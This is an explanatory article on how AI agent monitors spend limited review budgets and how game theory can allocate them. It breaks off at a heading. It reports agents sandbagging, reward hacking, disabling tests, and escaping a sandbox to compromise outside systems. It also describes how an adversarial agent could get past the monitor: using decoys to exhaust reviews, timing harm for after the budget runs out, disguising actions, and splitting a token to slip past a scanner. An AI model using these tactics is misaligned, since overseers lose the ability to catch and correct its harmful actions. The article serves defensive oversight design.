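# How an Adversary Can Exhaust the Monitoring Budget of an AI Agent, and How to Allocate the Budget Against It

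## What is a monitoring budget, and how can an agent use it up?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages, editing files or calling other software tools. A long coding job may take hundreds of actions, and a few of them could do serious damage, such as deleting a database or sending a password to a stranger. Companies therefore use a monitor, which is a system or a person that watches the agent's actions for harm. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) describe AI monitors as now the main way developers oversee the agents they run inside their own companies.

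A monitoring budget is the number of close checks a monitor can make in a given period, or the money or time available for them. It is limited because each check takes money and time. An agent that aims to cause harm, or that an outsider steers towards harm, could get the monitor to use up its budget on harmless actions and then take a harmful one.

### Two-stage monitoring

Developers commonly split the checking into two stages. A cheap first check covers every action and marks some as suspicious. Each mark is called a trigger, and the action that set it off becomes a candidate for review, which is the expensive second check by a strong model or a person. If the action is harmless, the trigger is a false alarm.

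Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system of this kind for Claude Code, a coding agent. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, as do edits inside the user's project folder. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The classifier first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it leans towards blocking, it processes the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. By design, the first pass raises many false alarms, most of which the second pass clears.

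OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed area of the computer with limits on files and network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent instead checks requests to cross the sandbox boundary, while routine actions inside it get no review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After a denial, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. So about 99% of the reviews ended in approval, even though no adversary was trying to waste them.

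Real systems can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes first and then a language model to check what the probes flag, though their systems target misuse by users. Any stage with a fixed capacity can run out of it, so the two-stage case also applies to systems with more stages.

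### A turn with 100 actions and 5 reviews

In an invented example, an operator sets a monitoring budget for each turn, meaning one stretch of an agent's work. A turn has 100 actions, and the monitor can carry out 5 reviews. Ten of the actions set off triggers, and one of those ten is harmful. In this example, a review always recognises harm, and the agent is allowed to continue after the reviews run out.

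If the monitor reviews triggers in the order they arrive, it reviews the harmful action only if that action is among the first five. The budget is exhausted when no reviews are left but the agent can still act. The agent can reach this point without setting off any extra triggers, by waiting until ordinary work has produced five. It can also get there sooner with decoys, which are harmless actions it takes to set off triggers and use up reviews.

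Now suppose the monitor collects all ten triggers and draws five at random. Each trigger has a 5 in 10 chance of review, so the monitor reviews the harmful action half the time, wherever in the turn the agent put it. Reviewing the first five would also catch it half the time if its position were random, but the agent chooses the position. To draw from the full list, the monitor must either hold all ten actions until the turn ends or review them after they have run, when the damage may already be done. A monitor that decides trigger by trigger has to guess how many are still to come, and the agent can influence that number.

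The example also assumes that the system fails open, which means that the agent continues unreviewed when the budget is gone. A system that fails closed stops the agent instead, which prevents the harmful action but also leaves the rest of the job undone. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the safety of systems with several agents, requires every defence to specify its fail mode, among other settings.

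Claude Code and Codex both have a stopping rule that resembles failing closed. Anthropic stops Claude Code after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session and hands over to the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. OpenAI ends a Codex turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. These rules guard against an agent that keeps attempting actions the reviewer denies, but they don't count false alarms that end in approval. Neither company describes a cap on the number of reviews, so repeated false alarms would cost money and take time without stopping the reviewer.

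### Hiding and overspending are different problems

An agent can hide a harmful action by making it look ordinary enough to set off no trigger. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, which may word its request to look benign or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. Hiding works even if the defender has an unlimited budget for reviewing triggers, unlike exhaustion, which works even when the first check marks the harmful action correctly. Hiding also needs different remedies, such as improving the first check or keeping a random reserve, part of the budget set aside for actions drawn at random whether or not they set off a trigger. Spreading 5 reviews at random over all 100 actions gives each action only a 5% chance of review, compared with 50% for each of the ten triggers when the defender draws from those alone.

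An outsider might also lure an agent into long, pointless work to run up the operator's computing bill. This need not use up the monitoring budget. How it affects monitoring depends only on how the operator funds the monitor. If monitoring gets a fixed share of the agent's computation, a longer run brings more reviews, but if it gets a fixed sum, the same reviews are spread over more actions.

### What runs out, and over what period

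A monitoring budget is easiest to reason about as a count of reviews, but the scarce resource is often computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's system adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. A budget in money works slightly differently from a count because some reviews cost more than others. In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, Ferrao and Kumar (2026) price their monitors by the amount of text the monitor reads, so a review triggered at the end of a long transcript uses more of the budget than one triggered near the start.

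The monitoring budget also includes delay, because an operator will tolerate only so much of it. Ferrao and Kumar note that checking an action before it runs delays the agent. Checking afterwards avoids the wait. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system that reads each session after it ends and passes suspicious cases to people. Such a system can find a harmful action and help repair the damage, but it cannot block the action.

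A human reviewer's attention declines gradually as requests accumulate, rather than running out after a fixed number of reviews. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's requests during a coding study. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the automated check's block rate stayed flat. The testers' block rate fell even though nobody was trying to tire them out. They were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless throughout, so the decline is more informative than the block rates themselves.

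A budget also needs a period. The denial limits in Codex apply to a turn, those in Claude Code apply partly to a whole session, and a team of human reviewers has a working day. (Hagag and colleagues use "turn" differently, to mean a single tool call.) If the period is long, an adversary can use up in the morning the reviews that the defender needs in the afternoon. If the same reviewers serve many agents, one agent's false alarms can use up the attention needed for another agent's harmful action. A budget that renews every turn limits exhaustion to that turn, but some reviews go unused when a turn is quiet.

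### Misaligned and hijacked agents

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user allowed, or it may make an honest mistake. In both cases the agent is not trying to defeat the monitor, though it can exhaust the budget by accident. The other two reasons involve an adversary. The agent may be misaligned and pursue goals that its operators do not want, or it may be hijacked and follow an outsider's instructions. The outsider typically plants these instructions in a file or web page for the agent to read, which is called prompt injection.

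Anthropic's engineers wrote in March 2026 that they did not see misaligned models in practice. The possibility became less hypothetical in July, when, according to Ferrao and Kumar, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations broke out of their isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but they did not run on those evaluations. Whether agents in such incidents have their own goals or only pursue an assigned task too hard is a separate question, and breaking out of a sandbox is different from using up a review budget.

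The adversaries differ in what they can know. A misaligned agent observes its own turn and notices which actions are delayed. Claude Code and Codex also give the agent the reason for a denial so that it can find a safer approach. The outsider behind a hijacked agent usually has to write the instructions beforehand, without seeing how many reviews remain. Either adversary may know the general rule, since OpenAI publishes the reviewer's default policy and the denial limits. Decoys use some of the attacker's resources too, and Hagag and colleagues include the attacker's budget, along with knowledge and persistence, when they specify each attack in their framework.

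A misaligned agent and an outsider also differ in what they lose if caught, though this is reasoning rather than measurement. When a monitor catches a misaligned agent, the operator learns something about the underlying model and can retrain or withdraw it, which ends every other copy's chance to act. An agent that cares about later opportunities therefore has reason to wait until it is unlikely to be caught. The outsider loses a planted page and perhaps an account, and can plant another page the next day. A real chance of detection may therefore deter a misaligned agent but barely deter the outsider, though Anthropic observes that blocking the action is the right defence in every case.

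### The game between defender and adversary

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Here the players are the defender, who sets the rule for reviews, and the adversary, who decides when to do harm. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. In the running example, if the harmful action escapes review, the adversary's payoff is 1 and the defender's is −1. Otherwise, both payoffs are 0. This is a zero-sum game because the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Real oversight is only roughly zero-sum, because false alarms waste the defender's time without helping the adversary, and getting caught can be far worse for the adversary than a payoff of 0.

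A best response is the choice with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other player does. If the defender reviews the first five triggers, the adversary's best response is to make the harmful action the sixth trigger or later, for a payoff of 1. If the defender reviews the last five, the adversary puts the harmful action among the first five instead. Any fixed choice of five triggers to review leaves five others where the harmful action would go unreviewed.

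The defender can solve this with a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses at random with set probabilities. If the defender reviews five of the ten triggers at random, each place has a ½ chance of review, and the adversary's expected payoff is ½ whatever it does. No other plan guarantees the defender a better result, because five reviews give the ten places review probabilities that add up to at most 5. At least one place therefore has a probability of ½ or less, and the adversary can choose that place. This proof assumes exactly ten triggers, so it doesn't cover an adversary that can add decoys.

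It also lets the adversary know the defender's probabilities. Commitment means fixing a strategy in advance, so that the other side can know it and respond. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes modeling AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a random allocation of scarce protection and an attacker observes the probabilities before picking a target. The probabilities do not reveal the result of the draw, so an agent that has read the rule "five of ten at random" still cannot tell which five will be chosen.

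As a precaution, Kim and colleagues assume that an attacker can see the whole audit rule, though they grant that this will seldom be true. They argue that attackers can often learn parts of a rule, and that a policy that still works after a partial leak should also do well in easier conditions. Their attackers are mainly people and institutions, such as annotators who corrupt training data, so treating the agent itself as the attacker goes beyond their proposal. The assumption of a known rule is close to accurate for a reviewer like the one in Codex, whose default policy anyone can read.

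## Why can't every action be reviewed?

The example of 100 actions and 5 reviews assumed a shortage of reviews. In a two-stage monitor, the shortage appears at the second stage, when a stronger model or a person has to work out which of the actions marked by the first stage are harmful. The first stage itself already covers nearly every action, since language models read quickly and cheaply.

### Rare harm and a 5% error rate

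METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, built a public dataset for measuring how well monitors detect misbehaviour by agents. MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), released in October 2025, has 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. Some contain reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a loophole in the task instead of doing it, or sandbagging, in which it underperforms on purpose. METR used language models as monitors to pick out these runs. The best monitors caught 80 to 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless runs.

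Even when a monitor seems accurate, its usefulness depends on how common bad runs are. Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs, of which 10 are bad. If the monitor catches 8 or 9 of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, it raises about 500 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 60 is real.

Let p be the share of runs that are bad, r the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are true is then pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). When p is small, f must be about as small as pr for half the alarms to be true. With one bad run in a thousand, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of around 0.1%, about one-fiftieth of the rate in METR's test.

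The 10 in 10,000 is an invented figure, and some misbehaviour is much more common. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of agents evading oversight in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. These included merging code without authorisation and quietly disabling tests. Monitors have also improved, and *hacktrace* (2026) reports one that catches 98% of coding shortcuts at a 1% false-positive rate. The table applies both pairs of error rates to 10,000 runs, taking 85% as the middle of METR's range.

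| Bad runs in 10,000 | False-positive rate | Bad runs caught | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 85% | 500 | 8 or 9 | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 98% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 200 | 5% | 85% | 490 | 170 | 26% |
| 200 | 1% | 98% | 98 | 196 | 67% |

So a good detector of common misbehaviour produces a list that people can work through. When the misbehaviour is rare, most of the same detector's alarms are false, and the harms that worry operators most are rare. The 98% is also an average over easier and harder cases. MultiMax, another detector in the *hacktrace* comparison, catches 92% of shortcuts overall but 71% in the part of the data where the agent could edit its own tests.

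METR doubts that good results on MALT are enough to show that a monitor would detect real risks. Most of MALT's bad runs come from models that METR instructed to misbehave, and many are obvious. An agent trying to escape notice would presumably be harder to catch. Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. MALT has 1,014 hand-checked harmless runs, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about one false alarm. In the *hacktrace* study, an outside annotator disagreed with 9 of 305 labels, often over whether an edit counted as a shortcut. At an error rate of one in a thousand, such disagreements could affect the measured rate more than the monitor's mistakes do.

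### What newer monitors change

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Pushing the auditors to catch more cases produced more false alarms to check. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. Someone making an estimate can correct for a known false-positive rate, but someone looking for the individual bad runs has to check every alarm.

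OpenTools' article on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. This ratio depends on how common misbehaviour is. With a 5% false-positive rate and a 98% catch rate, it implies that about one run in 30 is bad. If bad runs were as rare as in the first row of the table, there would be about 50 false alarms for each real catch.

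Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as auditors, and both refused to label the logs. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so the results would be comparable. An operator can't assume that the most capable model on sale will review the logs.

### The same run can be an alarm or not

The number of alarms also depends on which model does the monitoring. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour and half harmless answers to the same requests. It measured each model's false-positive rate and its miss rate, the share of misbehaviour it failed to mark. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70% and were high for most of the open-source models. Across most of the models, fewer misses came with more false positives.

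Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to monitor, using 153,581 examples, but it improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to its training examples. This matters for review budgets because a small specialised model is the obvious candidate for a first check that uses little compute. The result comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, though, and a larger one might generalise better.

Many monitors give a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator chooses the score that triggers a review. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models as judges of 2,904 coding sessions. An AI editor had inserted a failure, such as an exposed password or an unwanted deletion, into most of the sessions, and each judge scored severity from 1 to 10. In one session, the agent ran a full production pipeline when the user had asked only for a bug fix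 and tests. Apollo's reference score was 8, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another, the agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference score was 2, and Sonnet 4.6 also gave it 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7. If every score of 7 or more triggered a review, both sessions would be reviewed with GPT-5.5 as the judge and neither with Sonnet 4.6.

An operator with a fixed number of reviews can avoid part of this problem. Apollo Research points out that picking the 50 worst sessions requires only a correct ranking, whereas reviewing every session that scores above 8 requires accurate scores. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the operator can't rank the sessions until the batch is complete, which is also true of drawing at random from a full list of triggers.

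These results are partly circular, because other models produced the reference scores using information about the inserted failures. Apollo checked the scores by hand and agreed in 99 of 100 cases. Only 45 sessions were rated 10, the top of the scale, so the study gives little evidence about the catastrophic actions that are most important to catch.

### Can a second model clear the false alarms?

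An obvious response to 500 false alarms is to have a second model check every alarm, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. Suppose the second model also flags 5% of harmless actions and 85% of harmful ones, but makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would cut the 500 false alarms to 25 and keep about 7 of the 8 or 9 true ones. That would leave a manageable list of about 32 alarms, of which roughly one in five would be real.

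That result depends mostly on the assumption that the two models make independent errors. If the second model makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it clears none of the 500 false alarms. In practice, models share some of their mistakes. Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between the scoring errors of some pairs of Claude models, and 0.76 between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Averaging scores from different companies' judges worked better than asking one judge several times, because repetition removes random noise but not the judge's bias. A second check by a different company's model is therefore likely to clear more false alarms, though Apollo measured errors in severity scores and did not test this two-step arrangement.

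### A review often has to cover the whole history

The calculations so far have counted runs, but a monitor that blocks harmful actions has to judge actions one at a time. If a 5% false-positive rate applied to single actions, a turn with 99 harmless actions would produce about five false alarms, which would use up all five reviews in the running example even without decoys.

Judging each action separately also misses some harm. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt after spotting an authentication token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused the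 model and built a monitor that reads the whole session.

Rereading the whole session at every action takes a lot of compute. If a turn has 100 actions of equal length, and each review covers the action and everything before it, the first review reads one action, the second reads two and the last reads 100. The total is 5,050, compared with 100 if each action were checked alone. Monitors can reduce the computation by storing and reusing their processing of the earlier text. They can also review only every tenth action, but then up to nine actions run between reviews.

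Some failures don't show up even in a complete session. Stein, Brown and colleagues note in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that auditors can detect certain kinds of misuse and sabotage only by comparing many records, so judges that read one record at a time miss them. Giving an investigating agent the entire collection does not scale.

### How much reaches people

In March 2026, OpenAI gave figures for the system that monitors its own coding agents. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human teams, and many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity.

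If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, people reviewed at most about one session in 20,000. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would have raised a million false alarms over the same traffic. OpenAI must therefore have set a far stricter threshold for human review than the tests above used, or cleared nearly everything automatically first. We can't tell from the number of alerts how many harmful sessions never reached a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, which is reassuring about visible incidents but not about those that employees didn't notice.

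OpenAI has since added more checks. Its October description of the system lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, and audits of current traffic as ways to find what the monitors miss. The monitor for long-running models can also pause a session and alert the user, who reviews the alarm and can let the work continue if it is false. This spreads the reviewing across everyone who runs an agent, but it interrupts them. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less.

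Investigating a known incident takes far more effort than routine screening. After agents from OpenAI's evaluations compromised Hugging Face's systems in July, METR conducted an independent investigation. Hall and Thompson report that it had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript if the whole sum is divided among the transcripts. It repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR also warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and that one model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI's own, wider investigation may be much more expensive. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross,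 2026) puts its cost at $500,000 a day for 50 petabytes of data, though this comes from a small news site.

### What a human review costs

A person can take a long time to review one difficult case. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), machine-learning researchers spent about 90 minutes on each record of an AI research project. They struggled to find the sabotage even with a coding assistant and an AI-written audit report.

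At 90 minutes each, the roughly 508 alarms in the first row of the table would take one person about 760 hours, or 19 working weeks, to review. Most false alarms on a coding agent should be quicker to dismiss, and at five minutes each they would take 42 hours. With 20 million sessions, a 1% false-positive rate would produce 200,000 false alarms. Clearing them within five months would take about 20 full-time reviewers at five minutes per alarm, or 360 at 90 minutes. A large laboratory could afford to hire 20 reviewers, but a small company running the same agents could not.

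More reviewers would not necessarily give each alarm the same attention. The testers in Anthropic's approval study blocked fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, and by the end they blocked only about 5%. Reviewers get similarly used to approving actions when only one alarm in 60 is real. They can also stop only the bad runs that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 8 or 9 and a tired reviewer stops 5% of them, the expected number stopped is less than one. Trained security staff would probably do better than those testers, but the study did not measure how much better. An adversary could make reviewers' attention decline faster by raising false alarms on purpose.

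A small amount of human reading can still be very useful if people read the right transcripts. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models that were overt saboteurs. The automated auditor exposed only one of them. A person caught the other two by reading only some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. Three models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

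### Will cheaper models end the shortage?

The price of AI is falling so quickly that a shortage of reviews might look temporary. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The price of checking may be falling even faster. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how well models find errors in policy research papers. The lowest price at which a model could find half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. By July 2026, one model found 99% of errors in papers with a single error. Eighteen months earlier, the best models found around 30% of errors.

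Much of this objection is right about the computing part of the budget. Apollo's recommended judges cost between $0.04 and $0.89 per session, so grading 20 million sessions would cost between $800,000 and about $18 million, which a leading laboratory can already afford. The errors in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's papers weren't hidden by an agent that expected a check, so the 99% figure is probably too optimistic for sabotage. Even so, a defender who budgets only for model reviews should expect to buy many more of them next year.

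But cheaper models also make agents cheaper to run, so operators run more of them. If the number of actions grew 13-fold in a year, a 13-fold fall in the price of a review would leave the total bill unchanged. OpenAI's monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the agents' work, and that share need not shrink if agents and monitors get cheaper together. The estimate of a 13-fold fall also assumes a fixed level of ability, so it doesn't describe the price of the best monitor available, and agents are becoming more capable. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a hole in its sandbox and post a result publicly, where earlier models had given up. A monitor that was adequate for the earlier models may not be able to handle the newer one.

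A cheaper judge isn't necessarily faster, either. In Apollo's test, Gemini 3 Flash, the recommended cheap judge, took a median of about 36 seconds per session, while the much more expensive Opus 4.7 took about 20. Even if reviews were free, waiting 20 seconds before each of 100 actions would add 33 minutes to a turn. That is a rough upper figure, since Apollo timed reviews of whole sessions and was not fully confident in its timings.

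False alarms grow with activity unless the false-positive rate falls. At a 5% rate, 13 times as many runs would turn 500 false alarms into 6,500, however little each check costs. Better models may well lower the rate, as the detectors in the *hacktrace* study suggest, and they may clear more of the remaining alarms without human help. The rest still take minutes of a person's time, which has not become 13 times cheaper.

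## How should a defender choose what to check when it cannot check everything?

Police forces and coast guards had too few people to check everything long before anyone monitored AI agents. The U.S. Coast Guard lacks the boats and crews to protect American ports around the clock, so it randomises its patrols. Researchers model such problems as Stackelberg security games, in which the defender commits to a probability of checking each target before the attacker picks one. These games also cover targets of unequal value, unlike the earlier example of ten triggers and five reviews, where a harmful action was equally bad wherever the agent put it.

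### Targets, payoffs and coverage

A security game has a list of targets and a number of guards. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives each target four payoffs. The attacker gets g for striking the target when it is guarded and u when it is unguarded, and the defender gets G or U in the same two cases. The definition requires that guarding a target makes an attack on it worse for the attacker (g is less than u) and better for the defender (G is more than U). The payoffs need not add up to zero. For instance, a terrorist group may value the publicity of a failed attack even if that publicity does the police no harm.

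For each target, the defender chooses a coverage probability c, the chance that a guard is there. If there are K guards and each can protect any one target, the probabilities can add up to at most K. An attack on a target gives the attacker cg + (1 − c)u on average, where g is the attacker's payoff if the target is guarded and u is the payoff if it is not. The attacker's best response is to attack the target with the highest average payoff.

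To turn the probabilities into an assignment, a defender with one guard draws one target at random according to those probabilities. A defender with K guards can lay the probabilities end to end as segments of a line, pick a random point in the first unit of length, and mark further points one unit apart. It then guards every target whose segment contains a point. This method guards each target with its assigned probability and never requires more than K guards.

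Working with coverage probabilities keeps the problem small, because there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 actions out of 100 but only 100 probabilities to set, one for each action. Air marshals are harder to schedule because a marshal who protects an outward flight also has to protect a return flight. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) proves that the difficulty of solving a security game depends essentially on which assignments the defender can make. Reviews are an easy case if a reviewer can check any action.

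### Three targets and one guard

Suppose a defender has one guard and three targets, A, B and C, which are worth 10, 6 and 2 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The table compares four ways to use the guard.

| Coverage of A, B and C | Attacker's average payoff at A | At B | At C | Payoff from the best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
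| 1, 0, 0 (always guard A) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.333 each | 6.67 | 4 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 (in proportion to value) | 4.44 | 4 | 1.78 | 4.44 |
| 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2 | 3.75 |

If the defender always guards A, the attacker goes to B. Guarding each target equally often is even worse, because it leaves A unguarded two-thirds of the time. Guarding each target in proportion to its value does much better, but it still isn't the best plan.

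The best plan makes A and B equally attractive to the attacker. If all the coverage goes to those two, and c is the coverage of A, their payoffs are equal when 10(1 − c) = 6c, which gives c = 0.625 and a payoff of 3.75. One guard cannot push the attacker below 3.75, because that would take more than 0.625 on A and more than 0.375 on B.

Target C gets no coverage because attacking it, even unguarded, gives the attacker only 2, less than the 3.75 available from A or B. Moving 0.1 of the coverage to C would leave only 0.9 for A and B and raise the attacker's payoff to about 4.13. C needs protection only once A and B are so well guarded that the attacker would get less than 2 from them, which takes about 1.47 guards. With two guards, the best coverage is about 0.87 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.35 for C, and the attacker gets 1.30.

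### One linear program per target

When the two sides value the targets differently, making the top targets equally attractive to the attacker may not be enough, because the defender also cares which of them the attacker picks. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, describes a general method that divides the problem by the attacker's choice. For each target t, the defender finds the best coverage that would make the attacker choose t. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns:

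- Maximise the defender's average payoff from an attack on t, which is cG + (1 − c)U with the values for t.
- Keep the attacker's average payoff at t at least as high as at every other target.
- Keep every coverage probability between 0 and 1, and their sum at or below K.

The defender solves one such program per target and uses the coverage from the program with the best result. In the example, the programs for A and B both give coverage of 0.625 for A, 0.375 for B and 0 for C, with a loss of 3.75. The program for C has no solution, because one guard cannot make A and B less attractive than C.

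Now suppose the attacker's payoffs stay the same but the defender would lose 20 at A, 3 at B and 1 at C. The programs for A and B give the same coverage as before, but the defender's average loss is 7.5 if the attacker strikes A and 1.875 if it strikes B, so the method picks the result for B.

Computers solve linear programs quickly, but *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) notes that the basic method scales badly if the program has a separate variable for each possible assignment, since the number of assignments grows exponentially. Programs that use coverage probabilities avoid this, but they need extra constraints to ensure that a real assignment can produce those probabilities.

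### Why publishing the odds need not hurt

Announcing "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors would be foolish, but Conitzer points out that announcing you will play each move a third of the time does no harm. In a zero-sum game, committing to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts. In other games it can help, because the commitment influences the other player. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player gets 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to a single action and up to 2.5 by committing to a random choice between two actions. Being able to commit can't make the defender worse off, provided the attacker settles ties in the defender's favour, because the defender could always commit to the strategy it would have used in secret.

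All this assumes that the attacker may know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the attacker in the three-target example could see where the guard was standing, it would take 6 from B when the guard was at A and 10 from A when the guard was at B. Under the coverage that is best when the draw is hidden, the attacker would then take 7.5 on average, which is worse for the defender than the 6 it would lose by always guarding A.

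Partial leaks also help an attacker, who can infer that the guard must be at B after learning that there is no guard at A. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) shows that the defender then can't find the best plan from coverage probabilities alone, and must also consider how often it protects each pair of targets together. An AI agent may get such information by noticing which actions are delayed.

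A defender may also not know whether the attacker has seen the odds. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this often doesn't matter. If a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of the group, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides choose at the same time, so the defender can use it whether or not the attacker has seen the odds. The Los Angeles airport meets this condition, and so would reviews of single actions.

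The result can fail if the attacker strikes several targets at once. In one example, the attacker strikes two of three targets. The defender loses 11 if the most sensitive target is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. For each of the other two, the defender loses 3 if it is attacked while unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker can see how likely each target is to be guarded, the defender should guard the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, which makes the attacker choose the other two. If the attacker can't see this, guarding the sensitive target doesn't deter an attack on it and reduces the loss by only 1, so the guard is more useful elsewhere. By analogy, checking one kind of action heavily would not deter an outsider who wrote a hijacked agent's instructions without knowing the review policy, though it could still catch the action.

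### Ties and fragile commitments

In the version where the defender loses 20 at A and 3 at B, the attacker gets 3.75 at either target. The standard solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker then picks the target the defender prefers, which is B. The defender loses 1.875 if that assumption holds, but 7.5 if the attacker picks A.

The usual justification is that the defender can break the tie itself. If the defender moves one percentage point of coverage from B to A, the attacker gets 3.65 at A and 3.81 at B, so the attacker strictly prefers B. The defender's loss rises only to 1.905. A theorem by von Stengel and Zamir guarantees that, in nearly all games, a small change like this gets the defender as close as it likes to the result it would get if ties were broken in its favor.

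Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that the defender's best commitment is usually unstable, meaning that the attacker has another response that is equally good for itself but worse for the defender. When they fix the attacker's payoffs and draw the defender's at random from a continuous distribution, there is with probability 1 a single best commitment, which either uses no randomness or is unstable. When they draw both players' payoffs at random, a best commitment that uses no randomness is also stable with probability 1.

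The proof relies on the fact that a uniquely best random commitment always leaves the attacker indifferent between at least two responses. The defender would value those responses equally only by coincidence, and the difference in value is usually not tiny. If the defender's payoffs range from −W to W, the probability that the best commitment is random and this difference is at most Δ shrinks in proportion to Δ/W.

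Zero-sum games are an exception because responses that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, so the original three-target example is stable. The theorem does not cover security games, because it assumes a payoff is drawn separately for each combination of assignment and attack, while a security game's payoffs depend only on the target and whether it has a guard. But the example with losses of 20 and 3 is a security game and has the same weakness.

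A very small shift in coverage solves the problem only if the attacker calculates exactly. With payoffs of 3.65 and 3.81, an attacker that slightly misjudges the odds might still strike A, and the defender would then lose 7.3. A more cautious defender could cover A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The attacker would then get 3 at A and 4.2 at B, a clear difference, and the defender would lose 2.1 instead of 1.875. Bulinski and colleagues recommend planning for attackers that respond imperfectly, but they warn that existing methods for this don't scale.

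### What happened at airports and in Boston harbour

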